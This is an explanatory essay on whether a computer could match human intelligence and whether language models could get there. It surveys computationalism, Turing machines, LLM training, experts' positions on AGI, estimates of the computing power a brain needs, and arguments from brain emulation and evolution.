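# Can a computer match human intelligence, and can language models get there?

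## The two claims and what each one says

Whether a computer could be as intelligent as a person is one of the founding questions of computer science. In 1955 John McCarthy and colleagues proposed the research project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Most public argument about the question is now about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further.

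People debating this question tend to mix up two claims. The possibility claim is that some computer program, running on hardware that people could build, would match or exceed human intelligence. The route claim is that LLMs, extended by more training and external tools, can reach human-level intelligence. The best-known support for the possibility claim is computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation and so the right computation is enough to produce it. Computationalism gives much less support to the route claim, which a computationalist can reject without contradiction.

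The two claims are easy to confuse because "AI" has two senses. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes the older sense, the study of how far thinking is computable, from the popular sense, neural networks in general and LLMs in particular. He writes that AI in the older sense has not yet succeeded, though he sees no scientific reason why it cannot. He considers AI in the popular sense a success already, because people talk to computers every day and get answers to their questions, though he also calls those answers untrustworthy.

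### How the claims depend on each other

The possibility claim requires only one program, of any design, and nobody needs to know how to write it yet. The condition about hardware rules out some programs, such as one that consists only of a table storing a sensible reply for every possible conversation of 1,000 words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table would need about 10^4,699 entries, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody could run it, so it doesn't support the possibility claim.

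The route claim is much stronger. It requires that one particular family of programs contain a suitable program and that training find it. A family can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that these theorems guarantee only that good settings for the network exist. The theorems don't establish that training on a finite amount of data will find those settings.

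Suppose, for example, that an engineer trains a network on a million three-digit multiplications, and it keeps getting ten-digit products wrong however many examples she adds. This is decent evidence that this kind of network, trained this way, will not learn to multiply reliably, but not that computers can't multiply, since a pocket calculator does it with a short fixed procedure. If the network had succeeded, she would have shown both that her training method works and that a computer can multiply, because the trained network is itself a computer program.

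Let H be the set of programs that match human intelligence on hardware people could build, and let L be the set of programs that LLM training can produce. The possibility claim is that H is not empty. The route claim is that training can find a program in both L and H. The route claim implies the possibility claim, but H may contain programs of some other design even if it has none in common with L. Any argument against the possibility claim is therefore also an argument against the route claim, but the reverse does not hold.

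Success establishes both claims only if the tools are programs too. A chatbot that forwarded its hard questions to human staff would not show that a computer can match human intelligence. Web search is a less clear case because people write the pages, but a person in a library also relies on what other people have written.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so exact that someone could carry them out without any judgement or insight, as in long multiplication. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, to reason about all algorithms at once. It has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and a head that rests on one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states and follows a fixed table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and a given symbol under the head, which symbol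 to write, whether to move one square left or right or stop, and which state to enter next.

A complete machine can be tiny. This one adds 1 to a binary number, starting with its head on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, and stops with 1100 (twelve).

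Turing also showed that one "universal" machine can do the work of any of the others if its tape starts with a description of that machine. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine with a limited tape. Because it runs whatever program its owner loads, the possibility claim can be stated in terms of programs, without specifying the make of computer.

The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure. The thesis doesn't settle the possibility claim, though people sometimes cite it as if it did, because it covers people only when they follow procedures. The two sides dispute whether the rest of what people do, such as noticing that a friend is upset or having an idea for a novel, also comes down to procedures.

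The thesis covers LLMs. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) classes LLMs, autonomous agents and older symbolic programs as algorithms that a Turing machine can execute. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, but the random numbers normally come from another algorithm.

No Turing machine can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recalls older predictions that machines would never invent logical proofs or beat a top Go player, then lists computing functions like this one among the very few things machines can never do. Such a limit counts against the possibility claim only if people can do what the machine cannot.

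### How engineers make and use a language model

Training begins with a huge collection of text, which software cuts into tokens, units of roughly a word or part of one. The network receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and nudges the network's adjustable values, its weights, so as to reduce the average penalty

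Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the network gave to the actual token xₜ in the light of everything before it. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text supplies them.

To get an answer from the finished network, software feeds in a prompt, picks a token according to the output probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Rapaport quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram's description of this as producing a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far. He offers it "to a first approximation", and it leaves out four things about current systems.

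Reinforcement learning is further training in which the model produces many complete answers to a task, a checking program or a second network scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. For a programming task, the score may come from running the code against tests. For conversation, it often comes from a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Unlike next-token training, which favours what people wrote, reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including sequences of steps that no person wrote down.

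A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Each new token passes through the same fixed number of layers, so a hard question answered in one token gets no more steps of processing than an easy one. Intermediate text allows more steps and serves as working memory. To compute 47 × 68, for example, a model can first output 47 × 60 = 2,820 and 47 × 8 = 376, and both numbers are then part of its input when it produces 3,196.

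External tools are programs outside the network, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a file that serves as memory. To use one, the model outputs a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

That ordinary software is part of the harness, which manages the model's context (the text in front of it at any moment), its tools and its repeated attempts. A harness may condense an hour of work into a page of notes when the context fills up, or send the model back to fix a program that failed its tests. It may also run twenty copies of the model and keep the most common answer. Rapaport cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's distinction between a language model and the system that contains it. Rapaport calls this distinction important but mostly ignores it for convenience. It matters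 a lot for the route claim, because a network that cannot do a task alone may do it easily with a notebook and a calculator.

### Three readings of the route claim

"LLMs will get there" can mean at least three things, and people who appear to contradict one another are sometimes just using different ones.

On the text-only reading, a larger network with more text and more next-token training would alone be enough to match human intelligence. This is the boldest version and the easiest to attack. The tools reading also allows the additions described in the previous few paragraphs, which are reinforcement learning, chains of thought, external tools and a harness. It is the natural reading of the route claim today because it describes the systems that companies sell. The hybrid reading allows any deep learning system (one built from many-layered neural networks) that includes an LLM. For example,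 an LLM joined to a separate network that has learned from video what happens when objects fall or collide would qualify.

Each reading is broader than the one before it, so an LLM that reached human level on text alone would make all three true. A proof that no deep learning system could reach human level would make them all false. Evidence that next-token training cannot teach some skill refutes the text-only reading but may not refute the tools reading. A hybrid system could also reach human level while using the LLM for little more than producing language, in which case the hybrid reading would be technically true but would give little support to optimism about LLMs.

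### Performance, understanding and consciousness

In both claims, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and act, judged by what a system does. Whether the system understands what its symbols mean is a separate question, and so is whether it is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience at all.

In 1950 Turing chose to ask about performance. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, so he asked whether a computer could satisfactorily play the part of a person in a game of questions and answers. Rapaport reads this more as an account of how people come to treat something as intelligent than as a test of intelligence.

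Many writers deny that machines can understand or experience anything. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) hold that computers can at best partially emulate the human mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* classes LLMs as Turing-computable algorithms and presents an argument that no algorithm can capture qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Even if that argument is right, a machine without qualia might still prove theorems, run a company and learn Portuguese as well as anybody, which would make the possibility claim true. Denying that machines understand or are conscious becomes an objection to either claim only with the added premise that people need understanding or feeling to do some particular thing.

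The distinction between performance and understanding is less sharp in practice than it sounds. Turing noted that examiners already use oral questioning to find out whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". Rapaport takes up a similar contrast, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A system may do well in a friendly chat but fail under an expert's questions, and that is a failure of performance, whatever one thinks about meaning.

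### What counts as human level

Broadly defined, human-level intelligence means matching people across the range of tasks they can do or learn. Because people can learn new tasks, no fixed list of exams covers them all. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the danger of a fixed list with a robot whose engineer prepares it for handball and badminton, then finds that it cannot play polo.

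Their paper also sorts existing definitions into two camps. In one, intelligence simply is breadth of performance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, after collecting some 70 definitions, settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the other camp, intelligence is a hidden property that explains the breadth. Dhar and colleagues side with breadth and define a model's generality as its expected performance,

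E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q,

where f(t), between 0 and 1, is how well model M does on task t, and Q specifies how much weight each task gets. Written out like this, the definition makes two difficulties plain. Somebody has to choose Q, and a Q full of office work will give a different verdict from one that includes plumbing and childcare. An average also hides a lot. As Dhar and colleagues observe, two systems can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

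Company heads' definitions differ on these points. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, speaks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI at human level. He means a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used a looser standard, AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives both men's standards. A machine that outdid nearly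 every accountant, lawyer and programmer but never produced an original theory could meet Amodei's standard and fail Hassabis's. François Chollet, a researcher who designs AI tests, would instead ask how efficiently the machine picks up skills it was not prepared for.

### Who holds which position

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, is the most prominent opponent of the route claim. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, by Kahn's account, he said that neither LLMs nor training on text alone would ever bring machines to the human level, adding, "We need the real world." He does not object to the goal of human-level AI. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and the company is building world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. In October,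 he still saw a "huge gap to fill" between systems that understand language and systems that understand the real world (The Korea Times, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

Kahn's article groups Hassabis with LeCun as experts who say that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, but its quotes from Hassabis are milder. He called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, but he also said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", and the gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He seems to be calling for improvements to current systems rather than a fresh start. He has also shortened his forecast. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) puts his December 2025 estimate at five to ten years. By October 2026, in the profile that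 Mint ran as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected AGI within two to three years. He does not say how much of today's LLMs would remain after the breakthroughs he has in mind.

According to Kahn, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, assert that their companies' models are about to rival human intelligence. Amodei told the Davos audience that AI models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. These are forecasts about performance, and neither man says outright in the remarks Kahn reports that LLMs suffice. But their companies' leading models are LLMs with reinforcement learning and tools, so it seems fair to say that both men hold the tools reading by implication.

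Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a different kind of objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They think treating cognition as computation is useful for their science, but deny that it makes human-level machines feasible. They claim to prove that building such a system is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any polynomial in its size, which soon puts large cases out of reach. The proof concerns learning from data, so it would count against all three readings of the route claim, but it would not show that no suitable program exists. A reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), disputes the proof.

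Landgrebe and Smith go furthest, claiming that "no machine will ever achieve" AGI. The publisher's description of the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls it impossible for mathematical reasons. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics. They argue that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a human being, whether by writing equations or by training a network. They do not say that the brain's workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Strictly, then, their argument is about whether anyone can obtain the program rather than whether one exists in the abstract, although they state the conclusion as a flat impossibility. In 2022 Smith allowed a slight possibility of getting past the barriers, saying in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written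 by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that it would take "a revolution in mathematics" greater than the invention of the calculus. By 2026 the two doubted that the human mind could produce such mathematics.

| Position | Holder | Possibility claim | Route claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, and LLMs suffice | Amodei and Altman, by implication | Accept | Accept, on the tools reading |
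| Possible, after one or two more breakthroughs | Hassabis | Accepts | Doubts that today's systems suffice; his words are compatible with the hybrid reading |
| Possible, but LLMs do not suffice | LeCun | Accepts | Rejects the text-only and tools readings |
| No scientific reason against it | Rapaport | Accepts as an open prospect | Takes no firm side |
| Computation is a useful way to understand thought, but learning it from data is intractable | van Rooij and colleagues | Leave open in principle, deny in practice | Reject on all three readings |
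| Impossible for any computer | Landgrebe and Smith | Reject | Reject on all three readings |

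## How computationalism supports the possibility of human-level machines

Computationalism dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical devices. In their model, a neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock. It turns on if enough of its excitatory inputs were on at the previous tick and none of its inhibitory inputs were. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes AND if it needs both to turn on, and OR if it needs only one. An inhibitory input supplies NOT, and these three operations are enough to build any logical circuit. McCulloch and Pitts added that a network of such neurons, given a tape, could compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Real neurons are much more complicated and have no common clock, so the model made it plausible that brains compute but didn't establish it.

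Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is about behaviour rather than nerve cells. It describes a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. His prediction came true about 25 years late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a program side by side. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular sort of person, for the human 73% of the time. That doesn't establish human-level intelligence, because five minutes of chat tests very little of what people can do or learn.

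Turing's replies to objections matter more to the possibility claim than his forecast does. One objection was that the nervous system varies continuously, while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. Turing agreed about the difference but thought the interrogator couldn't exploit it. His example was a continuous calculating machine that gives slightly variable answers when asked for π. A digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. A machine can therefore give the same kind of answers as a brain without working the way a brain does.

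In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed the comparison with machines into functionalism, a theory that defines a mental state by what it does. A machine that sells a ticket for two coins, for example, has a "one coin received" state, which is whatever makes it issue a ticket at the next coin. That state could be the position of a gear or a charge on a chip. On Putnam's view, pain is likewise whatever state tends to result from injury and causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. If mental states are like this, they don't require brain tissue, and a machine made of silicon could have them too.

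Putnam later criticized computationalism, arguing that every ordinary physical system, under some description, goes through the states of every finite computing device, so it means nothing to say that the brain computes. Computationalists replied with stricter accounts of what it takes to run a program. The ticket machine must be one that would have kept the first coin if nobody had inserted a second, and a rock whose molecules are labelled to match the program's states fails that sort of test. The objection also does little to weaken the claim that human-level machines are possible, because even if a wall were running a chatbot in some sense, nobody could get an answer out of it.

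The philosopher David Chalmers defends one of the strongest versions of computationalism. In *The Singularity* (2010), he holds that a system in our world that duplicated both our outputs and our internal computational structure would also duplicate the important internal aspects of mind, including consciousness.

### Classical, connectionist and mechanistic forms

Computationalists disagree about what kind of computation thinking is. Classical computationalists model it on a Turing machine or a logic program. In Jerry Fodor's version, a belief is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", and reasoning transforms such sentences according to their form, much as a student rearranges an equation. Connectionists instead model thinking on a neural network, in which knowledge is spread over the strengths of many connections and there may be no separate symbol for "dog". Some connectionists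 think their account should replace the classical one, while others think neural networks are how the brain carries out classical computation.

An LLM is a connectionist system, although it runs on an ordinary digital computer. Classicists and connectionists therefore disagree about which program to write, and both can accept that a computer could match human intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus mostly attacked the classical form of AI. As Chalmers observes, Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but the brain could still be a connectionist mechanism.

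The mechanistic form, which Gualtiero Piccinini introduced in 2007, starts from the different question of what makes any physical system a computer. He answers that a system is a computer if it has the function of transforming a physical quantity according to a rule that would be the same in another medium. A brain can meet this condition without resembling a laptop. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar have argued that nerve signals are neither digital nor analogue in the usual sense. If they are right, the brain computes, but a digital computer would have to simulate its computation rather than run the same program. The mechanistic form therefore needs an additional argument about simulation to support the claim that human-level machines are possible.

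### The argument from physics

That argument doesn't need to mention computationalism at all:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as desired.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would behave as the brain does.
4. So some computer program would behave as intelligently as a person.

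Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to hold that something non-physical affects what the brain does. Premise 2 is harder to assess. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't establish it, because that thesis covers only what people can calculate by following fixed procedures, not physical processes such as a leaf falling.

Even if the brain obeys equations, it takes a further argument to show that a computer can compute what it does. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation has solutions that no Turing machine can compute, even though the starting conditions are computable. Their starting conditions are very contrived, and nobody has found anything like them in nature, let alone in a brain, but the example shows that a process can follow a law without being computable.

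In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A Turing machine can't do this for systems that vary continuously, so Deutsch's universal machine was a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer to any accuracy, but it may take far too long. Fully describing n interacting two-state particles can require 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

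If thinking depended on large, delicate quantum states, an ordinary computer might never be fast enough to match it, though a quantum computer could be. But there isn't much reason to think it does. In 1999 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states in the brain would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, whereas nerve cells need at least a thousandth of a second to do anything. Deutsch's principle remains a conjecture, but no known physical process violates it.

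Premise 3 can hold even though small errors would grow and soon make a simulated brain diverge from the original. The simulation only has to do something the person might have done, and a person's own brain is noisy enough that she might answer the same question differently on two identical mornings. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic storms even when its forecast of next month's storms is wrong.

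Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not establish the possibility claim, which requires hardware that people could build. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for simulating whole brains. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports their estimate that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43 operations per second. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10^18. At that level of detail, a brain simulation is about as impractical as the giant table of conversations. Landgrebe and Smith raise a separate objection, about obtaining an adequate model in the first place.

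### A theorem about neural networks

The universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko and others proved, has a similar gap, because it doesn't say that training will find suitable weights. In Cybenko's version, take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region K and any permitted error ε greater than zero. Then there are a number of units N and weights vᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ such that

|f(x) − Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in K,

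where the sum runs over the N units and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The case of a single input shows why this works. A large weight makes σ so steep that it is practically a step. One step up at 0.30 and another down at 0.31 make a narrow block, and a hundred such blocks side by side can approximate any gentle curve between 0 and 1. With ten inputs, blocks of the same width would have to fill a grid of 100^10, or 10^20, cells. Many functions have regularities that let a network approximate them with far fewer units, but the theorem puts no limit on N. It also doesn't guarantee a good approximation outside K.

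The theorem also applies to human behaviour only if we can describe that behaviour as a continuous function, for instance from everything a person has seen and heard to the probabilities of what she does next. It does rule out the objection that a neural network, simply because it is a network, cannot represent some continuous skill. But it falls far short of proving that a computer can match human intelligence or that language models can get there.

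### The emulation argument

Simulating a brain neuron by neuron would avoid the cost of simulating molecules, provided that most molecular detail makes no difference to behaviour. Chalmers builds his first argument for human-level AI on this prospect:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

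He uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop could prevent such a system from being built. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

Chalmers supports premise 1 with biology. Every other organ seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain looks like no exception. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose object that people can do something no computer can, and they argue for this using Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Chalmers thinks their arguments fail. He adds that even if they succeed, Penrose allows that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if it uses some non-algorithmic quantum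 process, engineers could build a device that uses it too.

This reply works only for Chalmers's conclusion, which covers artificial systems of any kind. The possibility claim is about computer programs, so anyone defending it has to show that Penrose is wrong about the brain.

Premise 3 is the easiest to defend, because Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. John Searle's Chinese room argument, that a program could behave perfectly and understand nothing, therefore doesn't challenge the premise. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that sends the same signals in response to the same inputs. Your other neurons carry on as before, so your behaviour doesn't change. If she repeats this until no neurons remain, your behaviour should stay the same throughout, whatever happens to your experience. Such a chip would be hard to make, because a neuron also responds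 to hormones, changes its connections and exchanges chemicals with its neighbours. The chip would have to reproduce these processes to whatever extent they affect behaviour.

Premise 2 is therefore the part of the argument most open to objection. It raises one question about computing power and another about knowledge of the brain, and they have rather different answers.

### How much computing power a brain needs

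A common way to estimate the computing power is to count signals. Neurons communicate mostly by brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that cross junctions known as synapses. Carlsmith takes a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives

10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 and 10^15 × 1 = 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

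In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of its synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. This addition takes one floating-point operation (FLOP), so the brain's signalling would need 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP per second. After allowing for learning and the processes that determine when neurons fire, Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. In 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and could perform about 10^14 FLOP per second.

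The firing rate Carlsmith assumes looks low compared with electrode recordings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives typical resting averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in the human cortex and hippocampus, and 10 to 20 or more in some cortical neurons during tasks. Carlsmith goes lower because electrodes tend to find the most active cells and because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the upper figure for signalling would rise only to 10^16.

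The bigger uncertainty is how much detail matters. The table compares Carlsmith's range with four levels from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Operations per second | Number of El Capitans, by arithmetic speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
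| The retina's job, scaled up | Moravec, 1988 | 10^14 | Under a ten-thousandth |
| Signalling and learning | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | At most about a seventeenth |
| Spiking neural network | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 | About 0.6 |
| Detailed electrical activity of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^22 | About 6,000 |
| Chemistry inside cells | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 | About 6 million |
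| Random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 | About 6 × 10^24 |

Participants at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie between a spiking network and the chemistry inside cells. Simulating cell chemistry would take ten million times as much computing power as simulating a spiking network, and is far out of reach today. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the roadmap's earliest dates for a supercomputer to simulate each level as 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for detailed electrical activity and 2044 for cell chemistry. The supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 floating-point operations per second in the standard ranking in 2022, so the first date was only slightly too early.

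Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are the judgements of a non-specialist who consulted more than 30 experts, some of whom disagreed with him. He also assumes that a powerful enough computer could do what the brain does, so his numbers are no evidence against Penrose. They do bear on the condition that the hardware can be built, and they're fairly encouraging because a program that matches people wouldn't have to copy the brain's methods and might need less computing power than any of these figures.

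Memory capacity and bandwidth are also constraints. Describing the state of each of 10^15 synapses with just one 32-bit number would take 4 petabytes, most of El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. A conventional simulation updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, and moving these numbers between chips can take longer than the calculations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, hardware's arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would cut the load by orders of magnitude, though few simulation programs support this yet.

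Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to run two models of the human brain, one with very simple neurons and one with five electrical compartments per neuron. They conclude that the more complex model would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 chips could in theory do over 10^20 low-precision operations per second. Neither model includes lasting changes to synapses, so an emulation of this kind could not form new memories. It would therefore fall short of human-level intelligence, which includes the ability to learn.

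### How far brain emulation has come

By September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues published their survey, nobody had emulated a mammalian brain, and work on much smaller animals was incomplete. An emulation needs a map of the brain's connections, recordings of its activity, and a model that fits both. Complete connection maps existed only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the fruit fly, with about 140,000 in the adult brain. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece was about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

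Recordings of neural activity lagged behind the maps. No one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell them apart. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm, and the methods were usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Looking deep inside a mammal's brain is very hard because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that an emulation of a mouse or a person would have to infer how neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules. Researchers have taken some steps toward this, such as finding that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex is a good guide to its strength.

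The models still had some successes. Simulated worms with simulated bodies reproduced several basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. On a much larger scale, Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale model on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. This was a test of computing capacity, since nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain to build the model from.

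The worm is the most sobering case. Researchers have had a map of its neural connections since 1986, but in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. The map leaves out how strong the connections are and which chemical signals modify them, and recordings of normal activity often fit many different settings of a model equally well. A single modern graphics chip has ample power to simulate the worm's neurons, so computing power can't be what is missing.

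The cost of a checked reconstruction of one neuron is also falling quickly, from roughly $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace. These difficulties make emulation an unlikely route to the first human-level machine, but they don't count against it in principle, and Chalmers's "within centuries" leaves a lot of time to overcome them.

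### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument does without a copy of the brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution did this, we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight, through random variation and the survival of variants that reproduced. The argument is that engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to produce it faster.

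Premise 1 is well supported, apart from the question of luck. Human-level intelligence may require a series of accidents so improbable that it arises on one planet in a trillion. The fact that it arose here doesn't rule this out, because creatures who can ask the question will always find that intelligence arose on their own planet. Similarly, a lottery winner can't infer from her win that tickets usually win. The ancestors of crows and octopuses split from ours long before any of them became clever, which suggests that at least part of the process isn't so improbable. But neither crows nor octopuses can do algebra, so they don't show that the remaining steps to human-level intelligence are likely.

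Premise 2 depends on engineers' foresight making up for the much larger scale of evolution's search. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animal life, and every animal was in effect a trial in a detailed world. Nobody has enough computing power to simulate all that. Engineers can skip a lot of it, since they don't need to evolve livers or immune systems, but nobody knows how much of the rest they can skip.

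This argument also doesn't show on its own that a computer could match human intelligence. Evolution built intelligence out of living cells, which shows that matter can be intelligent, but engineers who grew an artificial brain from cells would satisfy Chalmers's conclusion without writing a program. To conclude that a computer could do it, one has to add that a computer can reproduce what the cells contribute, which depends on premise 2 of the argument from physics. The two arguments are strongest together, because physics gives a reason to think a suitable program exists and evolution gives some reason to think a search could find one.

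The argument from evolution gives only slight support to the claim that language models can reach human-level intelligence. Training an LLM resembles evolution in that nobody designs the solution, but it rewards predicting text, and later completing set tasks, rather than surviving. Evolution produced intelligence once, without foresight and under one kind of pressure, and it doesn't follow that a different search will do the same. Chalmers listed machine learning among several possible paths to AI, alongside emulation and artificial evolution, and singled out only direct programming as unlikely to succeed. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat more than half. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms rather than building faster hardware.

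### Why the possibility claim needs less than computationalism

The arguments from physics, emulation and evolution concern what a system does, and none of them assumes that thinking is computation. Even if computationalism is false because real thought requires a conscious mind, a program might still match what people do, as pocket calculators already do in arithmetic.

Computationalism isn't quite enough to show that human-level machines are possible, either. If thinking is computation, then some program thinks, but it might need more memory or time than any machine could provide. Estimates of the brain's computing power partly address this problem, since the brain thinks with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and roughly 20 watts.

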